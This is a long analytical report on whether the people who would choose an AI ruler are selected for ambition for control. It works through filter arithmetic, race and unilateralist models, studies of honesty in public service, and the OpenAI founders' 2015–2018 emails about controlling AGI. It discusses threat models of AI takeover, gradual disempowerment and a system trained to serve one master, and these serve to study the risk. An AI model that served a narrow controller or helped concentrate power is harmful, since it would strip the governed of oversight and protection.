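# Adverse selection among the people who would choose an AI ruler

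## The argument, and who the choosers would be

An AI ruler is an artificial intelligence system with authority to make binding decisions over people, either in one field, such as public contracting, or in general. No state has given one general authority, though Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025. Some writers would go much further, for reasons that concern human politicians as much as machines. In IEET's *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview from a technology think tank, Mark Waser gives ego, pride and the "competitive desire for dominance" as the main reason people might make worse leaders than machines. Human candidates have to want office badly enough to fight for it, but a machine could be appointed without wanting it at all. Dakila's *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*,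 an essay from a Philippine activist group, presents a thought experiment based on the same hope, that replacing a well-meaning human autocrat with an AI would remove the fallibility of human good intentions.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) lists more general grounds for choosing an AI ruler. An AI takes in more information than people do, so it may judge more accurately; it lacks their moods and biases, so it may decide more consistently; and it has no personal stake, so it may be neutral. According to the paper, each of these is partly true, but having more information does not give an AI the right to decide. Once an AI governs, its developers and operators hold the power to correct its mistakes.

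Even if a machine with no craving for power would govern better than a person with one, people would still have to build it, decide what it aims at and put it in office. The worry about ambition then shifts from the ruler to these people, whose good character the machine's own does not guarantee. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), which proposes a form of AI-based government, faces this problem in the last step, setting the system up. That would take leaders who have no interest in power and who then step aside, but history suggests that people who put their energy into gaining power also want to keep it.

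In this report, a selector is a person or body with real say over which AI would rule, what it aims at and who can change it. In economics, adverse selection occurs when, for instance, the people most likely to claim on an insurance policy are also the most likely to buy one. Here it means that the people who seek or reach the position of selector are less suited to it than the pool they came from. The trait in question is ambition for control, or wanting to be the one who decides.

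### The argument in five premises

1. If an AI ruler takes office, some person or body will have chosen it.
2. The choosers will be the heads of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and the officials who run state AI programs.
3. People reach those posts through filters, stages such as entry, fundraising, promotion or resignation, that favour ambition for control.
4. People with strong ambition for control will choose an AI ruler that serves their own interest.
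5. No institutional check, meaning a rule or body that can stop or remove a leader whatever the leader wants, will prevent them.

Therefore an AI ruler will serve the people who chose it ahead of the people it governs.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply adverse selection. The conclusion that it causes harm also depends on the last two premises, so someone can think that lab heads are unusually fond of control and still reject that conclusion.

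*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how Premise 1 could fail, even though the premise sounds like a truism. Politicians start by asking AI systems which legislation to pass, then how to write it, then what the law is. Eventually, citizens still vote and ministers still sign, but AI makes the real decisions without anyone having appointed it ruler. Evidence that authority was shifting to AI through thousands of small acts of reliance, and that no one was in a position to refuse the overall shift, would refute the premise as stated. A weaker version would still hold, because whoever trained the model those politicians consult would have shaped its advice, perhaps without thinking of this as a choice about government.

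Whether lab heads and officials would be the choosers depends on who gets their way when people disagree over a model's aims or release. Such a dispute would support the second premise if a chief executive or minister prevailed, and count against it if investors, legislators, courts or staff did. The evidence on state projects so far consists mostly of forecasts. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States, or actors within it, built artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), liberal democracy would come to depend on the "goodwill and competence" of the few who controlled it.

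The premise about filters is the hardest to test, and people often offer the wrong evidence for it. Stories about driven chief executives show very little, because most people who run anything large are driven. Better evidence would compare the people who got through each stage with those who tried and failed or walked away, since even a mild bias can compound over several stages. Luck is a rival explanation. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier lab Anthropic, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that there is "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading these companies, and that power had concentrated "almost by accident". If he is right, selection for ambition is weaker than the argument needs. But ambition may still determine which fifty people become founders, even if luck determines which of them ends up with a giant company. Amodei also runs one of these companies, so he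 is not a neutral witness to how he got there.

Premise 4 needs evidence from cases where selectors had to choose between their own control and the stated public purpose. Without such cases, the debate rests on intuition. In a 2023 LessWrong forum discussion titled *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, one commenter doubted that anyone would try to give an AI the character of a dictator and expected builders to aim at something like "be good". The gears to ascension (2023), who had posted the link, replied incredulously that people would. The same user also made a more useful point, that most attempts to build a benevolent ruler would probably produce one that isn't benevolent. On that view, the outcome can be bad even when the selectors' motives are fine.

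A documented case of a board, court or legislature resisting a determined leader would weaken the last premise, and a case of one giving in would strengthen it. David Hume and James Madison thought good institutions could work even when the people in them were self-interested. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and catch abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies with this much capability. His main military fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

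### What choosing consists of

Choosing an AI ruler would involve a series of technical and legal decisions rather than a single appointment, and most of them would be made well before the AI takes office. The table lists who would probably make each decision, though this will vary between companies and states.

| Decision | In a frontier lab | In a state program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goals of training | Research heads, under the chief executive | The ministry or agency that commissions the system, with the contractor that trains it |
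| Writing the model constitution | A small group of staff, with executives' approval | Officials who draft the specification, or the lab that supplies the model |
| Controlling the weights | Security and computing staff, and whoever can give them orders | The agency or contractor that runs the data centre |
| Deciding on deployment | The chief executive and board | The minister or head of government who grants legal authority |
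| Altering the system or switching it off | The company, for any model it still runs | Whichever of agency and supplier holds the weights |

What the training goals can hide is easiest to see in a formula from Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Bill Hibbard is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Slightly simplified, let u(d) measure how good an outcome is by the lights of person d. An AI that serves a set of people can then rank outcomes by the weighted sum

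U = c(1)u(1) + c(2)u(2) + … + c(n)u(n),

where the weights c add up to 1. With equal weights of 1/n the system counts everyone alike. With weights in proportion to shareholdings it serves the owners of a company, and with a weight of 1 on a single person it has one master. No lab trains today's models on anything so clean, but the formula says exactly what a self-interested selector would tamper with. It also shows why a machine's lack of vanity proves so little. An AI that gives one man all the weight could be every bit as calm, consistent and free of ego as an AI that counts everyone equally.

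A model constitution is a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave and whom it should obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's. Amanda Askell is the primary author, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models made significant contributions. Anthropic uses the text directly in training. It lists three kinds of "principals", whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. If they conflict over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. OpenAI has a similar "Chain of Command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Some rules in an earlier version of OpenAI's document stood outside that chain. The blogger thezvi noticed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*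 that a revision had moved them inside it, so that whoever is at the top level can change the rest.

Both companies have publicly written that the company comes first, which is the best evidence for the second premise as it applies to labs. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects to this and argues that questions such as whether AI should pick bombing targets belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. The evidence is limited, though, because Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's general-access models and say that some specialised models do not fully fit the document. A system built to govern might well be one of those.

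The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or retrain it. Askell and colleagues write that if someone steals the weights, or a faction inside Anthropic bypasses its official processes, Claude should stop treating those people's attempts to oversee it as legitimate. Amodei points out that governments could also, in principle, seize large data centres on their soil.

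A lab most needs a state at deployment, because it can release a model to anyone it likes but can't make the model's decisions binding on citizens. Amodei writes that AI companies lack the "legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". An AI ruler would therefore usually have at least two selectors, one who controls the system and one who controls the office.

Whoever can retrain an AI ruler or turn it off after it takes power has power over it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate principals to adjust, correct, retrain or shut it down, because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without knowing it. That is a sensible precaution with a chatbot, but applied unchanged to an AI ruler, it would give the ruler's supplier a standing veto over the government. Outsiders also don't know exactly who formally holds that power. In *Open Problems With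 Claude's Constitution*, thezvi agrees that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but points out that who may amend it is still an open question.

### Ambition, dishonesty and overconfidence

At least four traits need to be separated when weighing the evidence against AI executives. Critics tend to lump this evidence together, as if each unflattering story supported all of their conclusions.

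Someone whose ambition is to achieve something would be glad, if a little sore, to see a competitor do it well, while someone whose ambition is for control would mind a great deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the second kind of ambition well in April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home. He wrote of a "ring of power" dynamic around artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). By this he meant the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", which makes people "do crazy things" (PC Gamer, 2026). He was diagnosing the contest over AGI, and his remarks are not evidence about his own motives either way.

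Dishonesty is also distinct from a desire for control, since a liar may want only money and a truthful person may openly want to run the world. Overconfidence is the trait most easily confused with a desire for control, because both lead people to think they should be in charge. But if a founder realizes that someone else would do the job more safely, overconfidence no longer gives them a reason to hold on to power, whereas a desire for control still does. A record of long hours, broken promises or wild forecasts is therefore only weak evidence about the third premise. Refusing to share or give up authority when the founder's stated purpose called for it is stronger evidence.

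### Temptation and distrust

Hibbard raised the worry early, in a book first published in 2014. In a section called "Temptation", he writes that a likelier threat than the conflict between AI and humanity shown in films is AI that enables "a small group of humans to gain power over the rest of us". He expects political, military and business leaders to see what the technology offers. For the rich and powerful, he writes, the obvious temptation will be to have their own minds occupy the largest artificial brains, perhaps for millions of years. Robot soldiers may tempt leaders to take over their own governments. Even the people who test AI systems will know that a system could serve their private purposes if they let it out.

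Hibbard's argument does not require a filter that favors bad people. Google's leaders "seem like decent folks", he says, and he reads the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", as an admission of the temptations they face. He also cites experiments in which people with social power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more. If power has that effect, it would apply to a citizen chosen by lottery as well as to a founder who fought for the job. So his argument supports the premise that selectors will choose in their own interest, but not the premise that the wrong people become selectors. Finding better selectors would therefore not be enough. Hibbard wants law and public opinion to treat the designers and managers of AI as agents of all humanity, with their work open to the public.

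Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are blunter. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise policymakers who accept the danger not to "give lab heads any sway". They want a global halt to the race to superintelligence, planned with experts in chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance, with no veto for AI developers. To them, top executives as of 2025 don't seem rule-abiding or honest enough to make deals with. If a lab leader must be consulted, they think, with low confidence, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is probably the "least bad option", because he is the only one who has consistently kept his word in the dealings they know of.

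This is testimony, partly from private interactions that outsiders can't check, and most of it concerns honesty. The companies describe their aims quite differently. OpenAI says it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and Altman said much the same in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares also write that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. This weakens part of the argument, because if others would remove Altman for a choice they opposed, he has less power to choose than his title suggests. However, a check that works by keeping "the money flowing" hardly protects the public.

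### Builders who share the worry

The people building these systems may understand the danger better than anybody. Amodei, ranking who might use AI to seize power, puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, the industry he works in. Askell and colleagues count a power grab by Anthropic itself among the most catastrophic outcomes. Illegitimate seizures of power used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. They therefore ask Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum essay, suggests that lab leaders "weren't strongly pre-selected for monstrousness" and are plausibly decent in the conventional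 way. It suggests they might use real moral reasoning to decide what an AGI should want, provided nobody pressed them to build a machine for maximising revenue.

All this is evidence against the crude version of the premise about self-interest, since a selector who wanted to rule personally would have little reason to train an AI to refuse him. The evidence is weaker than it might be, because the same company can rewrite the text and retrain the model, so the limit mostly reflects what the company intends now.

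Being alert to the danger of AI can also lead people to build it. Anthropic considers powerful AI dangerous but builds it as a "calculated bet" that, if it is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This reasoning may be sound, but any founder who trusts himself more than his rivals can use it, and each new lab gives the next founder another rival to fear. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some founders of frontier labs gave fear of Hassabis as their reason, and said it had left them no alternative.

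## How filters could concentrate ambition, and what studies of selection find

Someone who founds a frontier lab out of fear of a rival has taken a first step towards becoming a selector, but most people who could take that step never do. The eligible pool is everyone with the skills and connections to run a lab or a state AI program. At least four filters separate this pool from the handful of people who end up running one. Ambition for control could help a person pass all four, but so could other traits.

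### Four filters

The first filter is entry. Running a lab takes years of work with a good chance of failure, and anyone who takes the risks of AI seriously also has to live with the thought that they might cause a catastrophe. Someone who would enjoy being in charge of AGI for its own sake has an extra reason to put up with this, while an equally able person who just wants the job done well may be happy to let somebody else do it. The filter is probably weaker for officials, since a minister can give the AI brief to a civil servant who didn't ask for it.

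After entry there is a contest for money and posts. Economists often describe such contests with a simple rule, which Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, also use. If two rivals put in efforts a and b, the one who puts in a wins with probability a/(a + b). Suppose winning is worth v to that person and w to the rival. Each of them adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so that

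v·b/(a + b)² = 1 and w·a/(a + b)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives a/b = v/w. A founder who values the post twice as much as a rival therefore puts in twice the effort and wins two times out of three. The reason for valuing the post makes no difference, so someone desperate to do good with it has the same advantage as someone desperate to be in charge.

The third filter selects for leaders who keep racing when cautious rivals stop. A lab that stops for good can no longer build an AI ruler, so its leader's caution has no influence on which AI rules. The people at the top seem aware of this. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up, and Altman also argued for pacing. But as Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, the limits Amodei proposed depend on the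 whole industry coordinating, and both leaders' companies kept competing in the meantime.

Resignation is the last filter. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that same month that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Umoh describes the choice such people face in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as "exit" or "voice". People who leave gain the freedom to speak publicly, while those who stay have access and influence. Departures also change the group left behind, as happened when several safety researchers quit OpenAI. In a hypothetical lab, 30 of the 100 senior staff are seriously worried about its direction. If half of the worried people and a tenth of the others resign, the worried share falls from 30% to 19%, although nobody has changed their mind. But this filter sorts people by worry, which is only loosely related to ambition for control. Some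 people leave to run a lab of their own, and some with no desire for power stay because they think they can do more good inside.

### How a bias compounds

A made-up example shows how much several mild filters can concentrate ambition. Suppose 10% of the eligible pool is strongly ambitious for control, or odds of 1 to 9, and these people are twice as likely as the others to pass each of three filters. Each filter doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, then 4:9, then 8:9. Of every 17 people who pass all three, 8 are strongly ambitious, or about 47%.

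Only the ratio between the two pass rates affects the mix. A filter that lets through 2% of the ambitious and 1% of the rest has the same effect as one that lets through 80% and 40%. The ratio of two is an assumption, though, and the final share depends heavily on it. With a ratio of 1.5 at each stage the final share is 27%, and with 1.2 it is 16%. If all four filters doubled the odds, it would be 64%. Assuming a constant ratio also probably overstates the final share a bit, because people who have passed two filters are likely to resemble each other more than people in the original pool did.

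At 47%, the strongly ambitious are still a minority. How reassuring that is depends on how many of them it takes to do harm. If five selectors were drawn at random, the chance that at least one was strongly ambitious would be 41% from the original pool and 96% from the filtered group.

Filters also favour traits other than ambition. If ability is equally common among the ambitious and everyone else, a filter that also favours ability leaves the share of strongly ambitious people among those who get through at 47%, but the people who get through are better at their jobs. Honesty is more complicated, because it may be more or less common among the ambitious. Suppose half of the strongly ambitious are dishonest, compared with a fifth of the others. Suppose also that each of the three filters doubles a person's chances if they are ambitious, and separately doubles them for honesty in one case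 or for dishonesty in another.

| What the three filters favour | Share strongly ambitious | Share both ambitious and dishonest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the original pool) | 10% | 5% |
| Ambition | 47% | 24% |
| Ambition and honesty | 38% | 4% |
| Ambition and dishonesty | 63% | 56% |

If investors and boards are good at spotting liars, the people they promote can be much more ambitious than the pool they choose from, yet slightly less likely to be ambitious liars. If lying helps people raise money, more than half of those who get through are both ambitious and dishonest. So proof that AI leaders are unusually ambitious wouldn't show that they are unusually untrustworthy. To establish that, one would have to know what else the filters select for. An honest leader may still want an AI ruler that answers to them, but would be more likely than a dishonest one to admit it.

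### Optimists go first

Even a group of people with no ambition for control at all can end up taking its lead from its least suitable member. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider several agents who each have the power to launch some project and who each want to launch it only if it would do good overall. They don't know its true value, V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If V is negative, the chance that a given agent mistakes the project for a good one is

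p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. With N agents, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now suppose that five labs are each considering a project with a true value of −1, and that their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One lab on its own would have a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project's value to be positive. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%, and with ten labs it is 82%. The typical lab still gets it right, but the most optimistic lab decides what happens, and on average the most optimistic of five puts the value at about +0.16.

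Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and he was the one who thought "a few rabbits could do little harm".

This makes it hard to infer a leader's motives from their lab's decision to continue. Suppose four labs stop work on a dangerous model and a fifth carries on. In the example above, five entirely selfless leaders would produce this pattern about 40% of the time, so it doesn't show that the fifth leader craves power. That leader's reaction to learning that the other four had considered the same question and decided to stop would be better evidence. An optimist who cared only about the common good should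 find the news worrying.

The curse also works in reverse, when a plan needs everyone and any one party can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could have left the underworld if everything on earth had wept for him, but one giantess refused. An agreement to pause AI development is vulnerable in much the same way. If the true value of a pause is +1 and five labs judge it with the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them thinks it harmful and breaks it.

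Well-meaning labs could avoid this by pooling what they know, though people often still disagree after that. Each lab could also ask what the project is likely to be worth if it is the most enthusiastic party, and require a higher estimate before acting. If projects' true values are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on one above 1. With four labs, that rule cuts the chance of someone launching the project worth −1 from about 50% to about 9%.

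A third solution is to let one party decide for everyone. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work almost as well as the statistical solution. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend it, though, and prefer that people defer to existing laws and customs. In choosing an AI ruler, giving the decision to one person would remove the bias towards optimism but make that person's ambition matter far more.

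Two forum posts raise objections to the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat it as a flaw that afflicts all agents who act separately, including those who allow for their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their advice to conform. This is a serious problem for their advice but much less of a problem for the arithmetic behind the curse.

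Two of the assumptions also fit AI labs badly. Labs read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall back to 16%, but no lab would be able to notice the error. The other assumption is that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. Anthropic's "calculated bet" relies on the opposite, that powerful AI is less dangerous if a safety-focused lab builds it. Lab leaders who reason like that can agree completely about the dangers and still all press on, because each believes the technology would be safer in their own hands.

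### The race model

Competition can eliminate cautious people, but it can also make them take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

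A team counts its own success as worth 1 and a disaster as worth 0. If a rival succeeds, that is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then weighs the better chance of winning that it gets from cutting safety a little against the greater risk of disaster if it does win. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, these pressures balance at

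s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Take μ = 1. Two teams with maximum enmity settle on s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, while for five such teams the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to 60% with five teams and to nothing at all with two.

If each team learns its own capability, the risk at maximum enmity rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger as well. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams lower the danger by making it less likely that a weak and reckless team wins.

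Enmity in this model is close to ambition for control as defined earlier. Someone who wants AGI built well and doesn't care who builds it has an e near 0, and someone who needs to be the one who decides has an e near 1. But a founder who doesn't want power personally and sincerely believes that a rival's AI would be a tyrant also has an e near 1, and will cut the same corners. The model gives no way to tell these two people apart, and doing so may be hard in practice too.

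Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so in their model the race changes how teams behave but doesn't select for motives. They mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out. A team that hates losing gains more by cutting safety, and cutting safety helps win races, so the winner would probably tend to have more enmity than the average team. That would select for something like ambition, though how strongly is unknown.

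### Who wants public office

Nobody has collected data on the people who tried to run AI programs and failed. The evidence on who goes into government is better, but most of it concerns honesty or ability, and none directly measures ambition for control.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in the Indian city of Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more pay. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest reports would average a total of about 147, and 34% of the students reported totals that fewer than one honest person in a hundred would reach. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to prefer a government job, by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the reported total. Students who kept more money for themselves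 when they could have given it to charity also tended to prefer government jobs.

To test whether lying about dice rolls is related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had tracked through surprise visits for a separate study. Nurses with above-average dice totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing from work while still drawing their pay. As a check, the nurses' dice totals were compared with their doctors' attendance, and there was no connection. Ability made no difference to these results, so stricter exams would not have changed how many cheats got in.

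Denmark came out the other way round. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, fields that supply much of the country's senior civil service. The students guessed the outcome of a die roll 40 times and reported each guess only after seeing the result. An honest guesser is right one time in six, so someone who claims Y correct guesses has an estimated cheating rate of

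6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6).

A student who claims 20 correct guesses, for example, probably cheated about 40% of the time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, and the others 46%. The difference came mostly from the most honest students. Of those who almost never cheated, 53% preferred public service, compared with about 35% of those who cheated half the time or more. This single entry filter favours honest students by a ratio of about 1.5, somewhat below the doubling in the worked example.

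Hanna and Wang offer a simple way to think about why government would attract cheats in one country and honest people in another. A person applies for a government job if the salary, the satisfaction of public service and whatever they can make from corruption are together worth more to them than a private salary. Where bribes are common, the potential income from corruption is large, and dishonest people value it most. In Denmark, bribes are rare and a graduate's starting pay is about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month lower in government than in business, so people who care a lot about money tend to go elsewhere. Danish students who gave pay a high priority cheated more, and those who gave more to charity cheated less. Allowing for these two differences shrank the gap in honesty by 30%.

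Barfort and colleagues then asked the students which sector they would choose at various rates of pay. As the hypothetical government salaries rose, more cheats wanted government jobs, and once government paid 10,000 kroner a month more than business, the students who chose government were less honest than those who chose business. The exact pay gap at which this reversal happens is uncertain, because the choices were hypothetical and few students picked the lower-paid sector when the gap was extreme. The researchers also couldn't test whether low corruption itself keeps dishonest people away. Still, the Indian and Danish results together are hard to reconcile with the idea that power always attracts the wrong people. How much a post pays and how much its holder can get away with taking seem to matter a great deal.

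The best evidence on ability comes from Sweden, and it is encouraging. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked more than 200,000 candidates for national and local office to tax, school and family records. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had military conscription records, usually from age 18, which included an intelligence score and, for men who scored well enough, a psychologist's rating of their potential to lead. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on intelligence, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. Family privilege explains little of this, because elected politicians also did clearly better than their siblings.

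Scores rose at every stage, from losing candidates for the local council to winning ones, then to mayors, and then to members of parliament. The filters compounded as in the worked example, but here they worked in the public's favour. Mayors scored the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, although they earned much less. Dal Bó and colleagues think party screening, a strong interest in policy and good salaries for full-time posts all help. But they didn't measure honesty or the desire to rule, which could be strong even in a clever, calm and energetic politician.

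### Watching the losers

None of these three studies could observe how people who never got into office would have behaved there. Fehrler and colleagues avoided this problem by holding elections in a laboratory at the University of Konstanz, with 308 participants. In each round, four politicians, two from each party, each received 100 points and could spend some of them on a contest for their party's nomination. The two nominees made promises to three voters, and the winner then split 270 points between the voters and themselves, with no obligation to keep the promise. Every politician had to say in advance what they would promise and what they would give the voters if elected, so the experimenters could compare the winners with the losers.

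Each extra point that politicians spent to get nominated went with about 0.6 fewer points for the voters and a gap between promise and delivery that was about 0.75 points wider. The pattern held even when the experimenters refunded the spending, as they did half the time, so the big spenders weren't simply trying to recover what they had spent. Overall, this selection reduced what voters received by about 9%. A slightly lower bid still had nearly an even chance of winning, and Fehrler and colleagues estimate that the loss would be about 30% if the higher spenders always won the nomination.

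In other sessions, voters could see how much each nominee had spent. They were less likely to elect the big spenders, and the loss from selection almost disappeared. But the average amount that voters received didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of session, and Fehrler and colleagues call their evidence on transparency inconclusive.

### How far this carries over to AI

The laboratory contest is the closest of these studies to the premise about filters, because it shows people with worse intentions paying more for power. But the prize was money, and good politicians differed from bad ones in how they felt about lying and sharing. Someone who wanted to control the outcome and then gave every point to the voters would have counted as a good politician. A result about dishonesty therefore can't substitute for one about ambition, for the reason the table above illustrates.

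Research on founders' personalities does little to fill that gap. Psychologists mostly compare founders with managers or the general public on broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, which don't measure whether someone needs to be the one who decides. Frontier labs have also had very few founders, so an average across people who started restaurants and software firms is a poor guide to them.

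The civil service studies fit officials better than lab heads, though they concern students choosing a first job rather than people near the top of a government. Where appointment depends on loyalty, as in China's party system, a dice game would also fail to measure the trait that matters most for promotion. For lab heads, the Danish results are a little discouraging. Frontier labs offer wealth and influence that no ministry can match, and in Copenhagen the less honest students were the ones drawn to higher pay. The selectors in labs and the selectors in government could therefore come through filters that have opposite effects on honesty. People like the honest Danish students would probably be more common in a modestly paid agency that audits its staff than in a lab, or in an agency whose officials can profit from the contracts they sign.

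## OpenAI's founders negotiate over control of AGI, 2015 to 2018

Four of OpenAI's founders argued in writing about which of them should control AGI. Much of the argument is now public because two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, became competitors and went to court. Musk's lawsuit brought out some of the documents, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on a web forum, puts the emails in order. The emails are useful evidence because nobody has run experiments such as a dice game or a mock election on the founders of frontier labs.

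### A board of five

In May 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman emailed Musk that month that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic gives much the same reason for developing AI, which it calls a "calculated bet".

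A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would build the first general AI. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all".

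The plan had some sensible safeguards. The researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built, and their manager probably wouldn't sit on the board. Sharing decisions among five people is also far from dictatorship. But all five had founded technology companies, and Altman's email included no way to remove them. Altman was in effect nominating himself as a selector, because the unclear cases the five would decide would have included most of the hard questions about what an AI ruler should aim at.

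By November the plan was for a smaller board of Altman, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI launched in December as a nonprofit, and Altman wrote in his draft of the announcement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Three weeks later Sutskever told the others privately that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". The founders meant to spread the benefits widely, but they expected to decide for themselves what to release and when.

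Musk feared DeepMind, the lab that Demis Hassabis ran inside Google, more than any other rival. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His email offered no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy. Two months later he wrote that OpenAI existed to keep any one company or person from controlling AI.

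### Musk's terms

The question of control became urgent when the founders realised how much money they needed. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that the hardware for AGI would eventually cost up to $10 billion. Musk and Brockman agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and then a "government project", with only question marks for the date. In August OpenAI's software beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, which Musk called "the triggering event" for the next step.

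Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever later that month and sent Musk her notes. The two men wondered whether Musk required absolute control, and whether a broader board might overrule him if everyone else disagreed. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to them or Altman in the meantime. Until then they would accept Musk having near full control, provided he put in enough time. Sutskever had estimated in July that AGI was at least four years away, so on that timeline the limit would have taken effect before AGI arrived. Seven minutes after Zilis sent the notes, Musk replied that he found this "very annoying" and asked her to encourage them to go and start a company.

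The talks continued anyway, and on 4 September Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's share of the new company by text message. One of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. This is a second-hand report of Musk's position. The compilation attributes it to Brockman, but OpenAI (2024), in an account of the talks published during the lawsuit, attributes it to Zilis.

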